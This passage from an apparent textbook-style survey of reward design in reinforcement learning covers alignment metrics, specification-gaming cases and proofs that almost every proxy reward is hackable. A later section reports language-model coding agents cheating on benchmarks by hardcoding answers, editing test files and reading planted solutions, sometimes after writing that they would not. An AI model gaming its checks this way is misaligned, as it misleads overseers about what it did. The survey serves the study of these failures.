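A single badly ranked pair proves that a reward is wrong, but gives little idea of how wrong it is overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles between trajectories, and says which in each pair is better. The designer calculates the return of each under the proposed reward and counts how often the preferred one has the higher return. The score is Kendall's tau again, and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

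In the paper's example, a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Pair | The person prefers | Expected returns | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip or parked car | Safe trip | 10 and 0 | Yes |
| Safe trip or gamble | Safe trip | 10 and 4 | Yes |
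| Safe trip or crash | Safe trip | 10 and −50 | Yes |
| Parked car or gamble | Parked car | 0 and 4 | No |
| Parked car or crash | Parked car | 0 and −50 | Yes |
| Gamble or crash | Gamble | 4 and −50 | Yes |

Five pairs agree and one doesn't, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The full formula also allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. If the gamble and the parked car had the same return, P would be 5, X would be 1, and Q and Y would be 0, for a score of 5/√30, or 0.91.

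Calculating the coefficient doesn't require a trained agent or a formula for the true reward, so a designer can recalculate it after every change. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient, as long as the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

But the coefficient counts every pair equally. The one disagreement in the table is about whether a 10% chance of a crash is acceptable, and it lowers the score no more than a disagreement about two nearly identical safe trips would. Even a perfect score shows agreement only on the trajectories the person saw. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ a lot, for example by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 such trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200. More complex tasks may need many more. *Specifying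 Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses 500 to score rewards for driving, insulin doses and pandemic rules.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which fitted an expert's ranking better. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The ranking came from the task metric, so the coefficient was calculated from perfect information about what the expert wanted.

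Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners a harder task in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, and the practitioners had to set all eight weights to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers. They watched 15 pairs of video clips and could see each clip's return under their current weights. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

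Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs when the participant had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the participant had not. Participants who saw the coefficient also found the work less demanding, but it was still slow. They changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

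The evidence is thin because the study had only 11 participants. The five without the coefficient had an average success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward in that group had succeeded as often as the first, the average would have doubled. The difference between the groups was just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042, one-sided test). The coefficient plausibly helps, because it combines 15 comparisons that participants would otherwise have to keep in their heads, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Lunar Lander's standard reward, which was also written by hand, succeeded in every test run.

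### Rewards written by people outside the field

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) studied people who mostly had never taken a course in AI. In one part of the study, 15 people watched videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and described each task as a goal and as a reward. To describe the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To describe the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true.

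Only 18% of participants' goals were correct, compared with 47% of their rewards, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake in the goals was including a fact that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a version where people scored only facts, not actions, they got 67% of each right. People still strongly preferred goals, and writing a reward took them nearly twice as long as writing a goal.

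The results don't mean that beginners are as good at this as the experts in Hungry Thirsty. A reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in one video, in one setting with no randomness. The agents also couldn't get stuck in a loop and collect a fairly good reward forever, which was the experts' most serious problem. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

### Designing for several environments

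Many of the experts' rewards worked when the food was near the water and failed when it was far away. A designer who tests both layouts may fix the reward for one and break it for the other. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) present a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them automatically.

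Their method treats each reward as evidence about the true reward and assumes only that it produces good behaviour in the environment it was written for. More precisely, if θ is a possible true reward, the probability that the designer would write a particular reward in a particular environment is proportional to

exp(β × the return under θ of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

A higher β means the designer makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the true reward is either A or B, and β is 1. In one kitchen, the designer's reward makes a robot arm take a path that earns 3 under A and 2 under B. In another, a different reward produces a path that earns 2 under A and 0 under B. If A and B are otherwise equally likely and alternative paths score about the same under both, the first kitchen alone would make A about 2.7 times (e) as likely as B, and the second alone about 7.4 times (e²). Together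 they make A about 20 times (e³) as likely. In a new kitchen, the robot uses the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely each is.

Ratner and colleagues compared designing a reward separately for each environment with the usual approach of writing one reward for all the environments at once. Thirty people designed rewards for moving around a grid, and 60 designed them for a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51% less time on average. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments.

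In further tests on the grid, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It made little difference when every environment contained all five, because the designer still had to balance all of them each time. It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

In all these studies, participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to adjust sliders until it took that path. The studies therefore show that people can find weights more easily when they work on one environment at a time, but they don't test the earlier step of deciding what "careful" means around a vase, or which features to measure.

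The designer also has to choose the environments, and may not think of the one where the reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that suggests environments to the designer. After each version of the reward, the system works out which true rewards are consistent with everything the designer has written so far. It then looks for the environment where the designer's next version would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, if the designer has only seen food and water three steps apart, the system might suggest a layout where they are nine steps apart, because rewards that lead to the same behavior in the first layout can lead to different behavior in the second.

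He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the suggested environments tended to be ones where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster. The system can choose only from the environments it has, though, so the designer still needs a simulator or a large collection of recorded situations. If the reward fails in a situation very different from all of these, the designer will find out only after the car is in use.

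## Unintended behaviour in trained agents and how to recognise it

Checks before training will miss some faults in the reward function, which designers then have to recognise from the trained agent's behaviour. An agent that behaves strangely may need more training, but if the reward function favours the strange behaviour, more training will make the agent better at it.

### A boat, a brick and a walking robot

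In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the boat to finish quickly, and preferably ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. But the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and steered the boat in a large circle, timed to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

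The design failed at its first step, the choice of what to measure. The score may well be a fair measure of how well people race, since people who are trying to finish pass the targets on the way, but it was a poor measure for an agent that earned nothing by finishing.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another. The arm went wrong in several ways before it succeeded. To get it to pick up the first brick before placing it, they added a reward for grasping. Their published formula counts the brick as grasped once it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper can be that high. While they were still designing the reward, they calculated it from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking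 it up.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind retold the case in their 2020 blog post *Specification Gaming*, where they explain that the reward measured the height of the brick's underside. Turning the brick upside down puts its underside at the top, so the measured height rises without the agent grasping the brick. The designers chose a sensible quantity, height, but measured it in the wrong place. According to the post, a fuller description of a finished stack would also require the first brick to be the right way up and lined up with the top of the second, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

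In another of Popov and colleagues' failures, the rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip that was no use for stacking. They fixed these faults, and their trained policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. In one experiment, they replaced the intermediate rewards with a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. This was enough because they started each run at a random point on a successful trajectory, so the arm often began with most of the task done. However, the trajectories had to come from a controller that could already do the task.

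DeepMind's post drew on a collection of about 60 such cases. One came from a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, in which a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The post doesn't give the reward formula, but any reward for covering ground would apply to sliding as well as walking. *Specification Gaming* classes this as an exploited simulator bug. The designer made a faulty assumption about the environment, that the simulated physics would rule out movements like this one.

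### Bad reward or bad training

An agent can do something nobody wanted even when the reward is not to blame. Jueng (2026) gives an example in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper on a teaching tool for reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning agent moves around a five-by-five grid. It starts in one corner, eight steps from a goal worth 10 points in the opposite corner. Two pits are each four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run, every other step subtracts 0.1 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A pit normally subtracts 10 points, but Jueng changed this to a reward of 5 points in one experiment and 20 in another. In both experiments, the trained agent headed for a pit in all ten repetitions.

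The two rewards favour different behaviour, as a short calculation shows. Walking to the goal takes seven ordinary steps and an eighth that earns 10 points, so the return is

0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

Walking to a pit takes three ordinary steps and a fourth that earns the pit's reward, R:

0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

The two returns are equal when R is 7.774. A pit worth 5 points is below this threshold and gives a return of only 4.0, so walking on to the goal would earn more, but the agent failed to learn this. An agent that wanders at random is likely to reach a pit, which ends the run, before it reaches the goal. In Jueng's experiment, every training run ended in a pit, so the agent never received the 10 points for reaching the goal. A pit worth 20 points is above the threshold and gives a return of 16.86, so the agent trained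 with it had learned well from a wrong reward.

The two agents would look the same to someone who only watched them. An agent's behaviour depends on both the reward and how well the agent has learned to collect it, so a fault in either can produce the same path. Jueng at first mistook the agent with the 5-point pit for a case of reward hacking.

Comparing the trained agent with the best policy for the reward as written shows whether the reward or the training is at fault. Jueng found this policy with value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every cell and updates each one from its neighbours until the values stop changing. If the best policy also leads to the pit, the reward is at fault, but if it leads to the goal, the problem is in the training.

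Value iteration needs a complete model of the environment and a manageable number of states, which few practical tasks have. A designer can still take one run of the behaviour they wanted, perhaps demonstrated by a person, and compare its return under the written reward with the agent's. If the agent's unwanted behaviour has a higher return, the reward is wrong and more training won't help. If the wanted behaviour has a higher return, the agent has not yet found the best policy. The reward could still be wrong in that case, because another behaviour that nobody has thought of might have a higher return than both.

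CoastRunners fails this test, since the agent scored more by circling the lagoon than people did by racing. The case of the arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it is less clear. In the published reward, a finished stack earns 1 point per step and a brick in the gripper earns at most 0.5, so a brief drop in reward between the two would have been worth accepting. If the faulty version used similar numbers, the arm had probably just not learned enough.

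### What happens when agents improve

A larger network or a longer training run might help the agent with the 5-point pit, at least if it explores more as well. If the reward ranks the wrong behaviour highest, the same improvements should do harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated environments:

- In the traffic environment, the agent controls some of the cars on a highway, among others that follow a model of human driving.
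- In the pandemic environment, it tightens or relaxes restrictions on a population after seeing test results.
- In the glucose environment, it chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies.

For each environment, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and at least one proxy with a deliberate fault. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others used the wrong concept, replacing or leaving out something that mattered. One had the wrong scope, because it measured a suitable quantity over too small an area. Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the agents were by changing network size, training length, how finely the agents could choose their actions and how noisy their observations were.

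| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall as agents improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
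| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Concept | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking, in which more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so this proportion does not estimate how often real rewards fail. Wrong concepts led to reward hacking in three of four cases and wrong weights in one of four, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

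The proxy based on average speed can favour behaviour that increases total commuting time. In an invented example, ten cars share a 1,000-metre stretch of highway, and one of them, which the agent controls, is waiting to merge. If it merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second, and the ten trips take 500 seconds in total. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second, and their trips take 360 seconds in total. The average speed across all ten cars is then 22.5 metres per second, so the proxy favours staying put however long the car waits. But after the car has waited 140 seconds, the total commuting time exceeds what it would have been with merging, and it keeps growing.

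With a small network, Pan and colleagues' agent let its car merge. With a network above a certain size, the agent stopped the car instead, and the true reward dropped sharply. They call a sudden change like this a phase transition, and found one with four of the five proxies that led to hacking. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a well-behaved agent and no gradual decline to warn of the change.

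*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports scores for the same kind of traffic task. The true reward is negative because it counts commuting time against the agent. A policy that drove as people do scored −2,280. Training on average speed as a proxy produced a policy that blocked the on-ramps and scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad. Training directly on the true reward gave −930, so the agent could have done much better than the human-like policy.

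A designer who tested the proxy against recorded traffic would probably have approved it. When people drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, as Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed in the simulator. The correlation broke down because the trained agent stopped on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this pattern, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as human driving, but the policy trained on it earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy's true reward gives designers a usable threshold for "doing badly", whereas almost no proxy can meet the stricter standard of safety in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

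The true reward is often unavailable, so Pan and colleagues also asked whether a program could recognise a bad policy without it. Their simple detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one and flagged large differences. Different detectors did best on different tasks, so none was reliable across tasks.

Comparing only the actions of two policies can also hide a harmful difference between them, as Laidlaw and colleagues show with insulin. In their version of the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin, the reverse of the fault in Pan and colleagues' proxy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses doses similar to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Anyone who compares two policies should therefore look at the states they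 lead to as well as their actions.

### When the proxy is a set of tests

Language models now work as agents that read a task, run commands and edit files. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the typical reward for programming tasks. The agent gets a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and earns the reward if its changes pass a set of tests it can't see. The tests stand in for "solve the problem properly", but a repair copied from somewhere else passes them as well as one the agent works out itself. If the problem is too hard for the agent, copying is the only way to earn the reward. The paper found that on hard problems, leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and some did so even after recognising that they were in a benchmark.

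*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much a set of tests can miss, using 30 programming tasks that range from small parsers to operating system kernels. The agent develops its program against visible tests that check one feature at a time, and the researchers run hidden tests that combine features as a real user would. A program that passes all the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Every model could reach the top score on the visible tests, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. But an honest programmer who overlooked how two features interact would also leave a gap, so a gap alone isn't proof that an agent gamed the tests.

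Examining how an agent got its score is more informative than looking at the score alone. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Gabor and colleagues saw explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

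### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., September 2026) extends this kind of test beyond programming. Each task combines an assignment that calls for honest work, a planted clue that leads to a shortcut, and a definition of what counts as cheating. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, using only what the picture shows. The image file's metadata points to another file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

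The ten categories include mathematical research, creative writing, protein design, office work and board games. In the software engineering category, the project's history contains the official fix, and looking for it counts as cheating. The sycophancy category instead measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards what the user believes or would like to hear. The overall score is the average of the ten categories. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents, and the table gives each agent's results as percentages.

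| Agent | Overall | Software engineering | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 50 | 82 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 10 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 0 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 0 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 68 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 5 | 98 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 15 | 98 |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the official fix in software engineering tasks, but it cheated in 95% of the mathematical tasks. A developer who tested it only on software would have concluded that it was honest. The tools around a model also affect how often it cheats. With sycophancy excluded, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its maker's own software and 97% of the time with a general-purpose alternative.

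An explicit instruction helped some agents far more than others. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the task reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. Asking Gemini to submit its own work raised its score slightly, from 75% to 80%. For GPT-6 Astra, at least, the problem was mostly that the assignment implied a norm without stating it.

The agents' written reasoning did not reliably predict what they did next. After seven failed attempts at designing a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, and its next command opened the file. Agents also cheated more often when they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, in 75% of those runs compared with 62% of the others.

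On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer models did and acted on a smaller share of those they found. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit more faults. However, the older models were also trained differently, so capability may not be the whole explanation.

The overall rates don't measure how often these agents cheat in ordinary work, because in several tasks honest work can't succeed. The program that checks one puzzle, for instance, rejects the true number of jigsaw pieces and accepts only a planted number. The benchmark therefore often measures what an agent does after its honest attempts have failed. A low score shows only that an agent rarely took the shortcuts that Phan and colleagues planted. They attribute cheating to training that rewards results, which is plausible, but the benchmark tests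 finished models and can't be used to link the behaviour to any particular reward.

### Constraints as a remedy

If a designer knows which behaviour to prevent, one option is to forbid it instead of searching for a better weight. Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a second formula, the cost, and looks for the policy that maximises

J_proxy(π), subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

Here d is the highest average cost per run that the designer will accept. The taxi firm's limit on average energy use has this form. A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and finds the weight λ automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is safely within it.

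*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) reports a simplified experiment in which a cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true reward counts the patches that reach the bin. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, so covering a patch raises it by 1, just as vacuuming does. Carrying the dirt to the bin takes extra steps and adds nothing to the proxy.

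An agent trained on the proxy ended with 23 of a possible 24 clean-looking cells, two rugs over dirt and nothing in the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Hiding a patch now earned 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering one still earned 1. The new agent also finished with 23 clean-looking cells, but it used no rugs and delivered two patches. Someone who monitored only the proxy would have seen no difference between the two agents.

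In this small world, the cost measures the fault exactly. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, is under a rug or is still in the robot when the run ends, so

gain in proxy reward = patches delivered + patches hidden + patches left in the robot

If a program stopped the agent after K hidden or undelivered patches, the number of patches delivered would always be at least the gain in the proxy minus K. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a cap. The experiment kept λ fixed at 2, so the "constraint" was an ordinary penalty in the reward.

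Besides the change in penalty, the second agent trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty alone was therefore probably not enough. It corrected the ranking of policies, but the agent still had to discover a long sequence of actions that random exploration rarely produces, as with the 5-point pit. Even with the demonstrations and longer training, it delivered only two of the four patches. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the paper's accounts list a cost of 1 for an agent that covered nothing, which means it picked up one patch and never delivered it.

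All of this happened on a single grid layout that allowed only two ways to cheat, and Osei built the penalty around those two. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. A real kitchen robot could also push crumbs under the fridge or smear them too thinly for the sensor to detect, and the penalty would not cover either until somebody had thought of it.

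## Skalse et al. 2022: when a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer who penalises each way of cheating as it is found does not learn whether any are left. Ideally, the designer would know before training that a proxy is safe, meaning that an agent cannot score higher on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines this kind of safety formally and proves that almost no proxy has it.

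Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the two rewards are *unhackable*. The answer depends on the environment and on the set of policies from which π and π′ may come. Three more terms describe special cases:

- Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by ten gives an equivalent one, and so does potential-based shaping.
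- A reward is *trivial* if every policy earns the same return under it.
- R₂ is a *simplification* of R₁ if it turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, keeps every existing tie and reverses nothing.

Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with any other. Neither fact helps a designer much, because finding an equivalent reward requires already knowing how the true reward ranks every policy, and an agent learns nothing from a trivial reward. The useful proxies would be those that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

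Under this definition, a proxy is unsafe if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because nobody can predict the path training will take. They cite agents in a standard simulated running task that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that they broke the simulator.

### A robot with three rooms to clean

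The main example in Skalse et al. is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one each for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. Under [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4.

A designer could simplify the true reward by leaving out a room or by ignoring differences between rooms. Either simplification can be safe or unsafe, depending on the true rewards for each room.

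| True reward | Proxy | Choices that the two rewards rank in opposite orders | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) and bedroom with kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Yes |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None | No |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic with bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) and kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Yes |

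The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe for the true reward [1, 1, 1] because gaining a room that the proxy counts always at least makes up for losing the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe for [1, 1.5, 2] because cleaning more rooms always earns more true reward. Even the worst pair of rooms is worth 2.5, while the best single room is worth 2. This proxy is also a simplification, because it treats some of the true reward's eight different totals as equal and never reverses their order. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

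As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing that remains. This works when the remaining rooms count equally, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.1, 0.5] and the proxy is [1, 1.1, 0]. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so omitting it satisfies the rule. But the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.1) above the attic with the kitchen (1), while their true values are 1.1 and 1.5. An omission is harmless only if it is too small to outweigh any difference between two totals under the proxy, and checking that requires comparing every pair of choices.

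Even an unhackable proxy can lead to a poor result. A robot trained on [1, 1, 0] loses nothing by skipping the kitchen, so the true return may drop from 3 to 2 while the proxy return stays at 2. The definition permits this because it rules out a drop in true return only when the proxy return increases.

### Adding chance

So far the robot has made one fixed choice, but many learning algorithms produce policies that choose actions at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 0.5 under both the true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0]. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy return and halves the true one, so the first pair in the table is hackable when random policies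 are allowed.

The third pair also fails, because cleaning only the kitchen nine times in ten earns 0.9 under the proxy [1, 1, 1] and 1.8 under [1, 1.5, 2], while always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both.

When outcomes depend on chance, a proxy has to get the sizes of differences in reward right as well as their order. Suppose three neighbouring states have true rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and a pass-or-fail proxy gives them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse state above a better one. But staying in the middle state earns a true reward of 0.3 and a proxy reward of 1, while moving to one of the outer two on a coin toss earns an average of 0.5 under both. The proxy therefore favours staying, even though the coin toss has the higher true reward on average. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example to show that rounding a score to pass or fail can be harmful.

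### Why almost every pair is hackable

In every environment, a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically. If such a pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. In the shortest proof, the agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose which one to follow. Suppose a third policy, π, earns the same true reward on average as a mix with a 70% chance of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mix with a 50% chance. A mix with a 60% chance then earns more proxy reward than π but less true reward, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mix under both rewards, so both rank policies by the chance of the best policy in that mix.

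A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because it has no memory of the toss. In a corridor, tossing a coin once between "always go left" and "always go right" takes the agent to one end or the other. An agent that chooses left or right afresh at every step wanders around the middle. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is then

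J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This formula is linear, so a given change in the visit counts changes the return by the same amount wherever the agent starts from.

The cleaning robot's true and proxy returns depend only on the probability that it cleans each room. Suppose all three probabilities are 0.5, which gives a true return of 1.5 under [1, 1, 1] and a proxy return of 1 under [1, 1, 0]. If the probability of cleaning the attic rises by 0.1 and that of cleaning the kitchen falls by 0.2, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1. Halving both changes halves both effects, so making the step smaller does not make it safe.

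Each policy can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each probability. The points with the same true return as the starting policy lie on a plane through it, and those with the same proxy return lie on another. If the planes differ, they cross at the starting policy and leave a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. An agent that is free to move in every direction can enter this wedge with a small enough step. If the planes coincide, the two returns either rise together, which makes the rewards equivalent, or move in opposite directions, which makes them hackable.

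The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever its dynamics. It requires only that the set of policies contains a region in which every action probability can go up or down a little. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all policies contains such a region, so a proxy that ranks any policies differently from the true reward is either trivial or hackable.

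A designer might hope to avoid this by considering only the policies that training is likely to produce, such as those that score nearly the best possible return by the proxy. Another option is to consider only nearly deterministic policies, which almost always take the same action in a given state. Neither restriction helps, because both sets still contain a region with room to move. Take the proxy [1, 1, 0] again, and compare two robots:

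- One always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, for a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.
- The other always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, and cleans the attic 95% of the time, for a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95.

Both policies are nearly deterministic and nearly optimal under the proxy reward. Switching from the second to the first increases the proxy reward by 0.05 but reduces the true reward by 0.95.

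### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies has no such region, because any small change to a policy takes it out of the set. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, which is why two of the pairs in the table were safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on such a set, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it.

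The proof gradually turns a reward into its opposite and stops at the first tie. For example, if the reward starts at [1, 1.5, 2] and the kitchen's value slowly falls, the ranking of the eight choices stays the same until the kitchen is worth 1.5 and ties with the bedroom. The new reward, [1, 1.5, 1.5], adds a tie but reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable with the original but not equivalent to it. At 1.4 the kitchen ranks below the bedroom, and the two rewards are a hackable pair.

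The paper states this result for any finite set with at least two policies that have different visit counts, but it fails when the set has only two policies, because a second reward can only rank them the same way (equivalent), tie them (trivial) or reverse them (hackable). The result holds if the visit counts don't all lie on one line, which is true of the deterministic policies of almost any environment. It offers little practical help, since finding the first tie requires knowing the true reward.

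A simplification is harder to find because it must also keep every existing tie. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and T the number in which the visit counts of tied policies differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T is at most D − 2. Each independent tie removes one direction in which the reward can vary. At least two directions must remain, because with only one the reward can change only in scale or sign. The printed theorem counts independent directions among the visit-count vectors themselves, not their differences, which makes D one too large. For three separate options with two tied, it wrongly implies that a non-trivial simplification exists, though the only tie left to add would make all three equal.

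A two-room example shows how these limits work. At each step a robot chooses which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. The table gives the visit counts for its four deterministic policies. The last column is the return when the four choices, from left to right, earn rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1.

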